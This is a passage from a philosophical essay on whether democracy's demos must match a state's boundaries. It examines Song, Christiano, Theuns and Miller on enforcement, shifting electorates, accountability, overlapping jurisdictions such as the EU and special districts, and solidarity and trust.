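The more rights democracy includes, the more there is to disagree about and to enforce. Song includes freedom of religion and of nonpolitical speech as well as political rights such as the vote. She draws on the philosopher Joshua Cohen, who argues that citizens in a deliberative democracy owe one another reasons that people of different outlooks can accept. A majority that bans a minority's worship ignores reasons that the minority finds compelling, and so denies its members standing as equals, even if the worship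 has nothing to do with politics. In Song's view, a country that bans a religion is therefore less democratic as well as less free, even if its elections are honest.

She also requires equal opportunities to use these rights. People differ in money, access to information and motivation, which depends partly on how much free time they have. Someone with two jobs may care about a planning decision as much as a retired neighbour and still miss every meeting. An institution that corrects these inequalities needs tax collectors and schools as well as judges and police. Christiano similarly lists democratic rights, liberal rights such as conscience, association, expression and privacy, and an economic minimum.

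This makes the state harder to replace, because an association of volunteers might run an honest vote but would struggle to collect the taxes for a guaranteed minimum income. It also makes existing states look worse, because many that hold reasonable elections do badly on equal opportunity. That alone doesn't refute Song's claim, which is comparative.

### What the record of states shows

Political scientists have studied the related idea that countries should build a strong state before they democratise. Andersen and Doucette (2020), in *State First?*, examined eight versions of this idea using data for 1789 to 2015 from Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a research project that rates countries' political institutions year by year. Democracies survived longer and were more likely to become more democratic where the quality of the bureaucracy was high. This held for bureaucratic quality at the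 time of a country's first democratic transition and during later periods of democracy. But *State First?* reports no robust effect of state capacity, which political scientists usually understand as a state's ability to tax, control its territory and carry out its policies.

This is easier to reconcile with Kant than with Hobbes. If democracies depended mainly on fear of a strong power, greater state capacity alone should help them survive. The results suggest that how officials use power matters more than how much they have. The woman whose name vanished from the register needs an electoral office that applies the rules honestly, which more soldiers would not provide.

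According to a V-Dem policy brief, *administrative* state capacity is among the most robust explanations of why some democracies withstand leaders who try to weaken the checks on their power. This probably doesn't contradict the earlier result, since administrative capacity is close to what Andersen and Doucette call bureaucratic quality. It also doesn't add much independent support, because the brief cites their study as an example of the research behind its claim.

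The order in which countries acquire states and democracy appears to matter less than people have thought. Wang and Xu (2018), in *Awakening Leviathan*, use data from many countries over time to challenge the view that a strong state must come first, and examine the effect of democracy on state capacity. Democracy could strengthen the state because voters who want schools and pensions have reasons to support the tax offices that pay for them. *State-building prior to democratisation does not enhance economic development*, an article in The Loop, summarises its authors' book on the same subject. The book uses data from 1789 to 2019 to compare countries that democratised under different conditions. It argues that democratising before building strong state institutions does not harm economic growth, and criticises earlier work for comparing countries that were too dissimilar.

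Hanson (2015), in *Democracy and State Capacity*, studied social welfare in up to 153 countries between 1965 and 2010. He argues that either democracy or a capable state can improve development, but that combining high levels of both brings no extra benefit. This matters less to Song's argument than it might seem, because her claim is about political rights, and a country can have good clinics without free elections.

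The causal claims need some caution because countries with good civil services also tend to be richer and more peaceful, and statistical controls may not remove all such differences. Measures of democracy can also miss the equality that Song cares about. Song points out that Polity IV, an older index, requires only a fifth of the population to have the vote and rates Switzerland as fully democratic from the 1840s, over a century before Swiss women could vote in federal elections.

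More importantly for the state-bounded view, all these studies compare states with one another. They can help identify which kinds of state are good for democracy, but they include no democracies without states, so they cannot show that a state is necessary. I read them as fairly good evidence that a democracy benefits from honest and competent administration, but weak evidence that it needs a powerful state before it begins. There is also evidence that democracy helps protect rights. Christiano cites statistical work, including a study by Christian Davenport and David Armstrong covering 1976 to 1996, to argue that democracies with high participation and real competition protect basic rights significantly better than authoritarian states and weaker democracies do.

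### The European Union

The European Union is a closer test, because its electorate is much larger than the population of any state that enforces its law. Voters across the Union have directly elected a common parliament since 1979, and it makes most EU laws jointly with ministers from the member states. The EU's Court of Justice interprets this law and has held since 1964 that it takes precedence over conflicting national law. But if an employer in Portugal breaks an EU rule on working hours, a Portuguese court hears the case and Portuguese officials collect any fine.

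The philosopher Jürgen Habermas argues in *The Crisis of the European Union* (2012) that the European Union shows democratic law can be separated from the monopoly on force. The member states keep their police and armies but submit to law that none of them makes alone. He thinks people should help make this law both as citizens of the Union and as members of their own national peoples. In his view, the Union could then become fully democratic without becoming a state.

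One reply is that the Union still needs force and relies on its member states for it. The rule on working hours protects people in Portugal because Portugal has working courts, and the common parliament's laws would have little effect if the 27 member states could not enforce them. Christiano also wrote in 2011 that the Union was clearly not democratic yet. If that is still true, the Union can't prove that a full democracy could operate by relying on other states for force.

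I think this reply defends the claim that democratic law needs enforcement, but not the claim that the people who make a law must be the population of the state that enforces it. In the European Union, twenty-seven states already enforce laws made by one electorate, though imperfectly. Song can accommodate some of this, since she favours confederal arrangements in which states accept a common authority within agreed areas. But then the state's boundary is one useful boundary among several, and she needs other premises to give it priority.

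The European Union relies on its members to enforce its decisions, so enforcement is weakest when a member government is the one breaking the rules. In October 2021 the EU's Court of Justice ordered Poland to pay €1 million a day because it had not suspended a disciplinary chamber for judges. Poland did not pay, so the European Commission deducted the money from EU funds due to Poland. The EU would have less power over a country that received little money from it. A member can also leave, as the United Kingdom did in 2020. Germany also relies on its regional governments to carry out most federal laws, but its constitution lets the federal government compel a region that refuses, and gives no region a right to leave.

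### When the enforcer is the offender

The power a state uses to make officials obey courts can also be used to enforce unjust laws against powerless people. Hobbes accepts this. His sovereign makes the civil law and is not subject to it, because anyone who can bind himself can also release himself. Kant forbids the executive to make laws as well, which he calls despotism, but he gives the people no right to resist if it does. They may complain, but they must put up with even abuse they find unbearable. He argues that anyone able to restrain the supreme power would need at least as much power, and would then be the supreme power instead.

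Christiano, unlike either of them, limits the authority of democratic decisions. They have authority because they treat people publicly as equals, so a decision that clearly violates basic democratic or liberal rights has none. He thinks a law barring even one innocent citizen from voting in an election or two would lack authority, however large the majority behind it. A court may strike down such laws if it can reliably identify them and leave other laws alone, but he is unsure whether American courts meet this standard. He is sceptical of undemocratic remedies in general, because if a majority might abuse a minority, giving power to an even smaller group is unlikely to make people safer.

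A harder case is a state that used its power to create the minority. Holder (2011), in *Democratic Authority From the Outside Looking In*, describes how Canada brought indigenous peoples under its law. It removed children from their families, restricted who could legally belong to an indigenous community, and made the potlatch, a ceremonial feast at which hosts give away property, a criminal offence in British Columbia. The Saanich communities there had governed their territory long before the Canadian state existed. Holder argues that Canada forced them to share decisions with settlers, and that they did not simply find themselves outnumbered. The settlers' connection to them is now supposed to be a reason to give the settlers a say.

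Christiano replies that conquest plainly violates public equality, and that indigenous peoples may be entitled to partial autonomy or strong rights of consultation. But he gives priority to treating people justly now over undoing the connections that past injustice created. This priority seems right for settlers' descendants who have nowhere else to go, though it doesn't show that they should have an equal vote on how the Saanich use Saanich land. Canada's ability to enforce its laws also did not lead it to treat the people under them as members of the demos. Until 1960, First Nations people could not vote in federal elections without giving up their legal status.

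Kant's argument that nobody can restrain a supreme power assumes that there is only one. Many constitutions divide power so that officials in one institution can refuse or overrule another's unlawful orders. In September 1957 the governor of Arkansas used the state's National Guard to keep nine Black students out of a Little Rock high school, although a federal court had ordered the school to admit them. President Eisenhower sent in the army and put the Guard under federal command, and some of the soldiers who had turned the students away were then ordered to protect them.

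## Fixed membership, equal influence and accountable government

Song thinks it would be a mistake for a state to use a different electorate for each decision, even though it could do so and still enforce its laws and protect everyone's rights. She argues that political equality needs a demos whose membership stays much the same from one decision to the next, and that representatives can answer only to a public they can identify in advance.

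### A new electorate for every decision

Suppose that in one month a county has to choose a site for a landfill, decide whether to close a village school, and limit how much water farmers take from a river. The landfill affects people downwind of it, including some in the next county. The school matters to a few hundred families. The water limit affects farmers and everyone downstream, perhaps in another country. If people have a right to a say in whatever affects them, these decisions need three electorates, and hardly anyone will belong to all of them. Whelan made this point in 1983, and Song makes it central to her case against the inclusion principles.

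Song also applies the stability objection to the all-subjected principle, though less convincingly. Someone who lives in Sweden is always subject to all of Swedish law, so its tax laws and traffic laws bind largely the same people. The electorate would change mainly where a state used its power abroad, for instance through border controls or military action. The all-affected principle doesn't always produce shifting electorates either. Goodin's version gives nearly everybody in the world a vote on everything, so its demos would be stable. Defenders of the principle can therefore avoid the objection, but only by accepting a demos that Song considers far too large.

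If the electorate changes with each decision, officials will have to work out whom a decision affects before anyone can vote on it. Song expects that most political argument would then be about who should have a say rather than about the decision itself. She also thinks changing electorates would worsen the inequalities of money, information and motivation that already make influence unequal inside states.

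Money buys influence, so political equality requires some limit on the gap between rich and poor. Song thinks it would be nearly impossible to build support for redistribution among people who share a single vote and then go their separate ways. A group that exists only to choose a landfill site, for example, also has no tax system through which to redistribute.

Few people have time to study public policy, so they rely on parties, interest groups and the press to tell them what is at stake. *Global Democracy* (Oxford University Press, 2019), a textbook case study, argues that where such intermediaries are weak, elites rule mostly without serious check. It is about international institutions, but the argument also applies to shifting electorates. A party earns a reputation over several elections, and voters can use that reputation only if both they and the party return for the next one.

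The claim about motivation has weaker support. Song argues that people take part less when they doubt that they can make a difference. Her evidence, that turnout is highest in very small countries such as Malta, concerns the size of an electorate, not whether its membership changes. People might well be keener to vote on something that affects them directly. Parents who ignore council elections turn out when the council wants to close their children's school, and they know more about the school than most voters do. The problem would be having a great many such votes. Dahl asked how citizens could devote much time to any one unit of government if so many units affected them.

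### Who decides whom a decision affects

The political theorist Tom Theuns calls these changing groups floating demoi. He agrees with Song about them but thinks she doesn't explain exactly why they are a problem for democratic legitimacy, and he offers two objections.

Theuns argues that the inclusion principles do not escape the regress. Even if it is simply a fact that a decision affects someone, so that nobody needs to vote on whether she belongs to the demos, somebody still has to turn the principle into a policy and settle the hard cases. An agency or a court would have to decide, for example, whether a landfill affects a family five kilometres away who can smell it when the wind is in the east. Its rulings could determine who wins the vote. That is political power, so by democratic standards the agency needs authority from the right people. An election would provide it, but only after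 someone had settled who could vote in that election. If the agency instead answered to everyone its rulings affect, someone would have to decide who they are. A state with a fixed demos faces this regress when it begins, whereas under shifting electorates it returns with every decision.

This objection is weaker than it looks, because a fixed demos also needs officials to decide who belongs to it. An electoral registrar who removes a woman's name because he thinks she has moved away is ruling on membership. Theuns thinks everyone permanently subject to a state's laws should have a vote, and somebody has to decide who counts as permanent. He accepts that no demos has a perfectly democratic origin, and thinks we should judge a democracy by whether it gives a say to more of the people who live under its laws than the regime it replaced did. But if an imperfect origin doesn't disqualify a state,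 it is hard to see why it should disqualify an agency that identifies affected people.

The remaining difference is practical, but large. Checking where someone lives is fairly easy, and the answer stays the same for many votes. It is much harder to check whether a landfill affects them, and everyone involved will know which answer helps their side. The political scientist Ian Shapiro points out that courts already make such judgements in accident cases, where they work out who suffered harm and whose claim is stronger. But those courts assess events that have already happened, while an agency that drew up electorates would have to predict the effects of every option on the ballot before the vote.

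### Neighbours under different laws

Theuns also objects that shifting electorates would make it impossible to enforce the law. Suppose that each rule binds only the people entitled to vote on it. Ana belonged to the electorate that banned loud music after eleven at night, but her neighbour Ben did not, so only Ben may play the drums at midnight. Each rule could have its own enforcers, but then several forces would patrol the same street and none would have a monopoly on legitimate violence. Alternatively, a single police force could apply a different set of rules to each resident. Theuns argues that it would then be hard to say on whose authority the police acted, and impossible for citizens to hold them to account.

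Ordinary life would also become unpredictable. Before Ana rented a room to someone or sold him a car, she would need to know which electorates the two of them shared, because their rights against each other would depend on that. Few people know all the laws of one country, and here the laws would differ from person to person.

These problems arise from assuming that a rule binds only the people who can vote on it, but neither inclusion principle depends on that assumption. The all-affected principle concerns only who should have a say, so the electorate can vary while the territory where the decision applies stays fixed. If Danes had voted on the power station at Barsebäck, the result would still have been a planning decision about a site in Sweden, and Swedish officials could have enforced it in the usual way.

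Theuns could answer that this gives up self-government, because some people would live under laws they had no vote on. That is a good answer to the all-affected principle, but it doesn't work against the all-subjected principle, which gives a vote to exactly the people a law binds.

His argument is stronger where decisions conflict. If one electorate bans lorries from the main road and another bans them from the side streets, some authority has to decide where the lorries go. It has to outlast both electorates and have power over them, and people will want to know who can vote it out.

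### How often each voter wins

Miller gives a different reason for keeping the same demos. He understands influence as the capacity to move an outcome in the direction you favour. In a single decision, influence is unlikely to be equal because the majority normally gets its way. But he argues that over a series of decisions, each member can expect, statistically, to have a positive influence more often than not.

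Suppose, for example, that five people choose between two options by majority vote, and each is equally likely to favour either option, whatever the others think. One of the five, Eva, is on the winning side if at least two of the other four agree with her. The other four can vote in 16 equally likely ways. All four agree with her in one of these, exactly three agree in four of them, and exactly two agree in six. She therefore wins 11 times in 16, or about 69 percent of the time, and so does everyone else. Her chance of losing ten such votes in a row is less than one in 100,000.

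The advantage shrinks quickly in larger groups. Eva's vote changes the result only when the other voters split evenly. Otherwise they determine the outcome, and she is as likely as not to agree with it. Her chance of winning is therefore one half plus half the chance of an even split. With five voters, the other four split evenly 6 times in 16, which again gives 11 in 16. With a million other voters, an even split happens about once in 1,250 decisions, and she wins about 50.04 percent of the time.

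So "more often than not" is true in a large democracy, but only just. A person with no vote would agree with the result half the time, so having a vote makes Eva only 0.04 percentage points more likely to get what she wants. Being on the winning side is mostly luck here, and is not the same as influence in Miller's sense. Each voter does, however, have the same very small chance of casting the deciding vote.

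If three of the five always vote together against the other two, the two never win, even though all five have equal votes. Keeping the membership fixed does not help them. Miller recognises that his argument fails when the same majority wins every decision. He concludes that boundaries should enclose people whose interests overlap and interconnect, so that no such majority forms.

Stable membership matters less to this calculation than Miller suggests. If Eva voted with four new people each time, and their preferences were independent of hers, she would still win 11 times in 16. But stability ensures that everyone can take part in the same number of decisions. With shifting electorates, someone who lives beside a river, a motorway and an airport might vote thirty times a year while someone else votes twice. Stability also makes bargaining easier. Eva can support a colleague's library this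 year in return for his support for her bus route next year, and he has a reason to keep his promise if he will need her vote again. However, a fixed majority of three does not need to bargain with the other two.

A change of membership could help those two more than stability does. If four people with independent preferences join the group, the bloc has three votes out of nine. The two now win whenever at least three of the four newcomers agree with them, which happens 5 times in 16. James Madison defended a large American republic on similar grounds, and the Oxford University Press case study cites him to show that enlarging a demos can make a permanent minority less likely. It also mentions institutions that limit majority rule, such as requiring a society's main groups to agree before a law passes, or giving local assemblies powers of their own. Democracies have used these with mixed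 success.

### Roughly equal stakes

Equal votes could be unfair when some people have much more to lose, even if everyone had the same chance of winning. Oxford University Press' case study makes comparable stakes a condition of democracy. If two people have an equal say over something that matters far more to one of them, and no other issue makes up for it, the arrangement doesn't treat them as equals.

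Suppose a bus route matters nine times as much to Ana as to Ben, and a harbour matters nine times as much to Ben as to Ana. Equal votes look unfair on either question alone, but their stakes are equal across the two together. I think this is a better argument for a lasting demos than the arithmetic of winning, because only people who decide many things together can balance their stakes. If the electorate changed from issue to issue, it would have to weight votes separately each time to be fair, as Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey propose when they argue that power should be proportional to people's stakes in a decision.

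Christiano argues that residents of a state have roughly equal stakes because they share a common world. According to the case study, no such world exists between countries. Its author's interests are much more closely tied to those of other people in the United States than to those of people in China, or even Canada. Countries also differ in how much they depend on the rest of the world, with trade involving only 10 to 15 percent of some economies and nearly 60 to 70 percent of others. As Álvarez (2016) explains, Christiano therefore prefers a fair association of democratic states to direct democracy in international institutions.

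The trade figures partly support Song's doubt that stakes are roughly equal even within states. In a country where trade accounts for two-thirds of the economy, many people's jobs depend on what foreign governments do. People's stakes can also differ widely within the same country. A car worker in Windsor, Ontario, may have more at stake in Detroit, just across the river, than in Vancouver.

Christiano could drop the claim that stakes within a state are roughly equal and argue only that they are more equal within states than between them. That is quite plausible for schools, pensions, policing and most taxes. But this weaker argument supports a state-wide demos for those matters and leaves the question open for others. It also depends on comparisons that nobody has measured.

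### Knowing whom to answer to

Equality among voters does not ensure that the people they elect will serve them. When citizens hand over the power to decide, they need a way to hold the government to account and, if necessary, remove it. Lindberg (2009), in *Accountability*, treats this as the core of accountability, but finds well over a hundred subtypes and usages of the word and warns that it is losing its meaning. Philp (2009), in *Delimiting Democratic Accountability*, also argues for a careful definition. Theuns draws on Philp's analysis in requiring officials to inform people about their decisions, explain them and justify them.

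In the case of the landfill, the county council would have to publish its decision and the cost, say why it chose that site, and show that its reasons were good enough. This would not make the council accountable unless residents could also reject those reasons and act on that judgement. Theuns thinks this helps explain why democracy needs free speech, a free press and freedom of assembly. Without them, people cannot find out what the government has done or compare their judgements before an election.

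*An Interactionist View of Accountability* stresses that accountability basically takes place after the event. Suppose that the council approves the landfill this year, the smell begins next year and the next election is two years after that. With a fixed electorate, most of the people who have lived with the smell can vote against the councillors responsible. If the electorate changed with each issue, the next vote might be about an airport and bring together people who have never heard of the landfill, so the councillors would have little to fear from them. This difference is the best reason for Song's claim that representatives need to know in advance to whom they are accountable. Representatives will take more care this year if they expect the same people to judge them later, although many voters will have forgotten or never known what the council did.

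However, officials don't always need to know who will judge them. A ladder company doesn't know in advance who its ladders will injure, but it knows that anyone injured by a faulty one can sue. Similarly, a government could have to answer in court to anyone its decisions harm. A court can award compensation or stop a project, but it usually can't replace a government just because people want different policies. Song's premise is therefore more convincing about elections than about accountability in general.

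Song also cites the political theorist Seyla Benhabib, who argues that democratic laws require closure because representatives must be accountable to a specific people. In *Reclaiming Universalism* (2005), Benhabib says that empires have frontiers while democracies have borders, since democratic rule acts in the name of a particular constituency and binds only that constituency. But closure does not require a state, since a city or a federation can also have a definite public to which its representatives answer. Benhabib and Archibugi discuss alternatives to the sovereign state in *Toward a Converging Cosmopolitan Project?*, a published conversation in which Benhabib says that democracies require "boundaries, not borders". She thinks people need to know which body is responsible to whom, but sees no reason why that boundary should follow the border of a state. *A tale of two demoi* (2017)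 also separates the logic of democracy from that of the state. It argues that a demos has to be seen both from outside, as a whole, and from inside, as relationships that its members negotiate with one another. It adds that reliance on the idea of the sovereign state has obscured how these views are related.

### Outsiders who bear the costs

Even if a democracy's laws bind only its own constituency, its decisions can harm people elsewhere. Suppose a filter for a power station would cost a country 5 million euros and prevent 2 million euros of damage at home and 8 million across the border. A government that answers only to its own voters has a reason not to buy the filter, although the total benefits are twice the cost. Making the government more accountable to those voters would strengthen that reason.

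The foreigners can't hold the voters to account either, because voters don't formally answer to anyone. *What Will You Tell Them When They Ask You?* (2026) describes ordinary citizens in a democracy as formally unaccountable, as they were in classical Athens, and treats this as part of what makes the people rulers. A minister who permits the pollution must explain herself to the voters, who need not explain to anyone why they elected her.

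The remedies Song discusses for this problem would give outsiders some of what accountability requires. If Britain and France exchanged seats in their parliaments, as Schmitter suggests, the visiting members could question ministers and put their answers on the record. If the visitors could also vote, they could sometimes change the result, but twenty British votes in the 577-seat French National Assembly would matter only when the French members were almost evenly divided.

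Under Miller's earlier proposal, foreign representatives would speak without voting. The host government would have to listen to their objections and might feel obliged to reply, but the representatives could impose no penalty except embarrassment. Michael Saward's proposed cross-border citizen forums would do more to inform people. Neither government would have to accept a forum's conclusions, which Song thinks could at best represent the informed view of the populations concerned.

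Song argues that even if the all-subjected principle allows unequal forms of participation, it seems to give everyone a state coerces an equal say in which form they get. A French law granting Britons a voice without a vote would not meet that requirement if only the French had decided on it. A treaty comes closer, since both governments must agree to it, although a weak government may have little choice.

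Treaties can also impose consequences on a government without enlarging any electorate. In the 1920s and 1930s, fumes from a smelter at Trail, in British Columbia, damaged farms and forests in Washington State. The farmers had no vote in Canada, but the two governments agreed to submit the dispute to a tribunal. It ordered Canada to pay compensation and, in 1941, set rules for the smelter's emissions. The farmers still depended on their own government to take up the case and on Canada to accept the tribunal, so a stateless farmer or one from a much weaker country might have got nothing.

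It would be a mistake to demand that every government answer to everyone it affects the way it answers to its voters. Philp warns that inflated demands for accountability, including demands on international institutions, can threaten the consolidation of democracy. A new democracy that had to satisfy foreign critics as well as its own citizens might find it hard to satisfy either. But this is no objection to a limited duty to compensate people for serious harm.

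### Bodies with overlapping membership

Many democracies already have more than one demos. The US Census Bureau counted about 39,500 special districts and about 12,500 independent school districts in 2022. A special district is a local government with a narrow task, such as supplying water, running parks or fighting fires. Many hold elections and levy taxes, and their boundaries often differ from those of towns and from one another. Two neighbours may therefore vote for different water boards and pay different rates, without the chaos that Theuns predicts.

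These districts are evidence against a single demos for every purpose, but they do not support a demos whose membership shifts. Each district has a known territory and usually lasts for many years, so its officials know whom they will face at the next election. State law creates the districts and limits their powers, and state courts settle disputes between them.

The European Union adds overlaps that cross national borders. Benhabib describes how EU citizens who live in another member state can vote and stand for office in its local elections, and also take part there in elections to the European Parliament. An Italian living in Malmö can therefore vote for the city council there and for the national parliament in Italy. The two bodies decide different matters, and each still has a register of its voters.

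Voters may lack the motivation to take part in elections for specialised bodies such as the Dutch water boards, which maintain dykes and manage water levels. The boards' boundaries largely follow the flow of water, and foreigners who live there legally can vote for them, though not in provincial elections. When the boards held a separate postal election in 2008, fewer than a quarter of voters took part. Turnout rose above 40 percent in 2015, when the vote was held on the same day as provincial elections. People seem more willing to vote for a specialised body when they are already going to the polls, which fits Dahl's worry about time.

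Giving more votes to people with higher stakes has its own dangers. In 1973 the US Supreme Court allowed a water storage district in California to restrict voting to landowners and to weight their votes by the value of their land. The majority reasoned that the district had a narrow purpose and affected landowners far more than anyone else. In his dissent, Justice William Douglas pointed out that a single company had enough votes to elect most of the board. During a flood in 1969, the board declined to divert water into a lake bed where that company leased farmland. Because the voting rule measured stakes only by land, residents who owned none had no vote, although a flood could destroy their homes too.

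The creditors in an American corporate bankruptcy are perhaps the closest existing thing to a demos formed for a single decision. When a company proposes a plan to reorganise its debts, only creditors whose rights the plan would alter can vote on it, and this electorate breaks up afterwards. They vote in classes of similar claims. A class accepts the plan if more than half of its voting creditors approve and they hold at least two-thirds of the money owed to those who vote. The procedure works partly because debts are much easier to measure than most interests. It also relies on a judge, whom the creditors do not elect, to rule on disputed claims. The judge can sometimes impose a plan on a class that voted against it.

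## Solidarity and trust

Song's second reason for matching the demos to a state is that states have become the main places where people develop concern for one another and the trust that lets them act on it. She thinks citizens need this concern because people who lose a vote still have to live with the winners, pay taxes that benefit them and bargain with them again. The creditors of a bankrupt company, by contrast, can vote on a plan without caring what becomes of one another afterwards.

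Song takes her definition of solidarity from the political philosopher Andrew Mason. People who have solidarity give one another's interests some weight for their own sake. A shopkeeper who wants her customers to prosper only so that they will spend more has no solidarity with them. Song takes her definition of trust from the sociologist Charles Tilly, who describes it as placing "valued outcomes at risk to others' malfeasance, mistakes, or failures". Either can exist without the other. A passenger trusts a pilot with her life, although he may not care about her at all. A father may care deeply about a son who gambles and still refuse to lend him money.

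Most surveys measure trust rather than solidarity, usually by asking people whether they can trust most others or need to be very careful. This affects how we should read the evidence, because someone who trusts strangers not to rob her may still vote against paying for their medical care.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Solidarity in Social and Political Philosophy* also distinguishes solidarity among the members of a group from solidarity with other people, such as earthquake victims in Indonesia. According to the entry, the philosopher Andrea Sangiovanni would call one-sided help charity or humanitarian aid, because solidarity is something equals do together. Song's argument is about the mutual concern that a common demos would need. A country can send generous aid to Indonesia without its citizens and Indonesians having that concern for each other.

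### What solidarity and trust are supposed to do

Deliberation requires people to listen to their opponents and sometimes to give way. Song points out that someone who gives up a position she feels strongly about to reach broad agreement trusts others to do the same for her later. Selfish people can also make such bargains if they will need each other's votes again. Solidarity matters more to a minority that has nothing to offer in return, because the majority then has no selfish reason to listen. Miller adds that people who feel solidarity are reluctant to impose divisive policies and won't support parties that openly favour one section of society.

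Solidarity is also supposed to support redistribution. Suppose a worker has a 10 percent chance of losing €20,000 in wages next year. A fair price for insurance against that loss is €2,000, so she might buy it out of self-interest alone. For a colleague with a 1 percent chance of the same loss, the fair price is €200. If the state charges him €2,000 too, he gives €1,800 to other people. Song thinks self-interest can explain why people support insurance they need, but not why they support programmes such as food stamps or housing subsidies that mainly help people worse off than they are.

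In most countries more than half the population earns less than the average income, so a selfish majority could vote for redistribution without the support of the rich. But that majority has no selfish reason to help the poorest tenth in particular. If self-interest explained most support for redistribution, one would also expect more support in more unequal countries. The political scientist Peter Hall compares income inequality with support for redistribution, using survey data from 1999, and finds that inequality accounts for only about 3 percent of the variation between countries. Solidarity may explain some of the rest, though this finding doesn't show that it does. Trust matters too, since a voter who wants to help poor families may oppose a programme if she thinks officials will steal the money.

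Tilly connects trust with participation through his account of **trust networks**, the ties through which people regularly take risks on one another, such as those in families, congregations and savings clubs. People have often kept these networks away from rulers, who might tax them or seize their property. But people whose pensions depend on the state and whose children attend its schools have much to lose if it works badly. They acquire, in a phrase that Song quotes, "an unbreakable interest in the performance of government".

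This interest gives people a reason to vote, but they can have it without caring about other voters. Distrust can also bring people to the polls, such as to remove a corrupt mayor. And Tilly's mechanism isn't limited to states. A saver in Lisbon has a strong interest in how well the European Central Bank does its job, though Portugal doesn't control it.

### Obeying a law one voted against

Miller thinks solidarity also leads people to obey laws they dislike, out of respect for fellow citizens who are expected to do the same. He writes that a democracy "cannot rely on coercion as the main instrument to enforce its decisions", but doesn't explain why.

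Part of the reason is that a state can prosecute only so many people, so each offender's risk falls as more people break the law. Suppose a tax office can prosecute 500 people a year, and that evading a tax saves someone €1,000 but brings a €5,000 fine if the office prosecutes. If 1,000 people evade the tax, each has an even chance of prosecution and an expected fine of €2,500, so evasion doesn't pay. If 100,000 people evade it, the chance falls to 1 in 200 and the expected fine to €25, which deters hardly anyone. The United States had a problem like this under Prohibition, which began in 1920 with about 1,500 federal agents to enforce it in a country of more than 100 million people.

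Police officers, judges and tax inspectors also have to do their jobs mostly without anyone forcing them. A state could hire a second police force to watch the first, but then it would need some reason to rely on the second.

This qualifies the premise that democracy needs an enforcer. The threat of punishment can give people the assurance Hobbes wanted, but only while most of them comply anyway. A state's monopoly on force therefore can't secure democracy by itself, and a body with little force may govern quite well if people are willing to obey it. The European Union relies heavily on this willingness, especially among national officials and judges.

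Miller's point shows that democracy needs willing obedience, but not that it needs solidarity. People also obey out of habit, because they think a law is fair, or because they accept the procedure that produced it. Foreign residents mostly obey laws they had no vote on, whether or not they feel much concern for the citizens who made them.

### Nationality, principles and cooperation

If democracy does need solidarity, the case for the state depends on where solidarity comes from. One answer is nationality. John Stuart Mill thought free institutions "next to impossible" in a country made up of different nationalities. Miller, in *The Coherence of Liberal Nationalism*, sets out modern versions of the claim that a common national identity creates the trust democracy needs and the solidarity that sustains a welfare state. He thinks people can share a national identity while disagreeing about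 religion or the monarchy, and that each generation can revise what belonging to the country means. South Africa's national anthem, for example, combines an Afrikaans anthem with a Xhosa hymn and is in five languages.

Some questions, like whether a country should be a monarchy or a republic, don't allow such compromises, and Miller accepts that the outvoted side may no longer recognise the country as its own. Nationality is also a poor argument for bounding the demos by the state, because it supports a demos that matches the nation, wherever the state's borders lie.

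Another answer is allegiance to common principles, such as free speech and equal rights, which Song describes as Habermas's view. Miller objects that these principles differ very little from one liberal country to another, so they can't explain what binds people to their compatriots. He adds that religious conservatives may find it easier to accept a vague cultural identity than a list of liberal principles. The first objection is a problem only if the principles are supposed to pick out a particular people, and Habermas doesn't want them to stop at national borders.

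Habermas's account also relies on institutions, not on principles alone. In *¿Por qué necesita Europa una Constitución?* (2002), he distinguishes a nation of citizens from a people united by origin, language and history. The democratic state gave strangers a common legal status as citizens, and with it a new, abstract kind of solidarity. National feeling and democratic citizenship strengthened each other through the nineteenth century, as people transferred their loyalties from localities and dynasties to the nation.

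That brings him close to the view that people develop solidarity by cooperating under shared institutions. Song doesn't commit to a single source of solidarity, but her argument needs something like this view, because she says people are more likely to trust each other when they meet within stable state institutions. Of these explanations, only this one makes the state essential to people caring for one another. A state takes in nearly everyone who lives in a place and keeps them together when cooperation becomes a burden, since taxpayers, unlike club members, can't resign when their neighbours need the most help.

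Miller suggests that the choice between cooperation and a prior shared identity may depend on how much one expects of democracy. The more one wants people to settle their differences by deliberation, the more one will look for an identity they shared before politics. This is a problem for Song, who expects a lot of deliberation but doesn't want to rely mainly on nationality. She needs evidence that institutions can produce most of the solidarity and trust that deliberation requires.

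The political scientist Rainer Bauböck argues that without a settled core population, living under the same government won't lead people to feel duties of solidarity or even to obey the law willingly (quoted in Pellegrino 2018, *The circumstances and context of bounded democracy*). Pellegrino replies that nobody has shown that a cosmopolitan order couldn't produce the motivation it needs, and that feelings towards compatriots may change as historical conditions change. That is a fair reply to the claim that wider solidarity is impossible, but it gives little reason to expect such solidarity soon.

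### Whether larger institutions could do the same

If states created solidarity among people who had little of it before, a larger institution might do so too. The historian Eugen Weber's *Peasants into Frenchmen* (1976) cites official figures from 1863 showing that people in 8,381 of France's 37,510 communes, with about a quarter of the population, spoke no French. Schools, roads and military service did much to make them think of themselves as French citizens. In 1800, a defender of the state-bounded view might have said that Bretons could not share solidarity with the rest of France.

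Habermas sees no reason to suppose that civic solidarity must stop at national borders. He thinks a European version would require a civil society organised across borders, a public sphere and a shared political culture. *Habermas and the Preservation of European Modernity* explains that he wants newspapers and broadcasters in each country to report what people in the others are arguing about, so that the same debate can take place in many languages without a centralised European media. He proposed a referendum on a European constitution as a first step.

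In 2005 France and the Netherlands held referendums on a constitution for the European Union, and about 55 percent of French voters and 62 percent of Dutch voters rejected it. Habermas had hoped that a constitution would help produce solidarity among Europeans, though he expected this to take a long time. The votes don't refute him, but they suggest that a constitution may need some of that solidarity in order to be adopted. French governments had built national solidarity partly by methods that a modern federation couldn't decently use, such as punishing children for speaking Breton at school.

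In an article on European solidarity, Kommer observes that the EU has no transnational welfare system and that resistance to creating one is still "tremendous". The EU's ordinary budget is about 1 percent of its members' national income, while their governments together spend nearly half of it. *The Future Soul of Europe* argues that further integration will require extensive trust, particularly for majority voting and military action, but that this trust need not rest on a shared European identity. If that is right, weak attachment to Europe is less of an obstacle than nationalists think, but people would still need some other reason to rely on foreign voters, such as experience of institutions that treat them fairly. In *Why Europe Needs a Constitution*, Habermas says that the EU's opaque decisions, and the lack of any chance to take part in them, have instead made its citizens distrust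 one another.

### Solidarity without outsiders

Some philosophers think a group can have an identity only in contrast to people outside it. If so, solidarity among all human beings would be incoherent, and no institution could create it. Abizadeh (2005), in *Does Collective Identity Presuppose an Other?*, examines two arguments for this view. One, from Hegel, is that a person can see themselves as a self only if another self recognises them. The other, from Charles Taylor, is that people develop a sense of who they are through dialogue with others.

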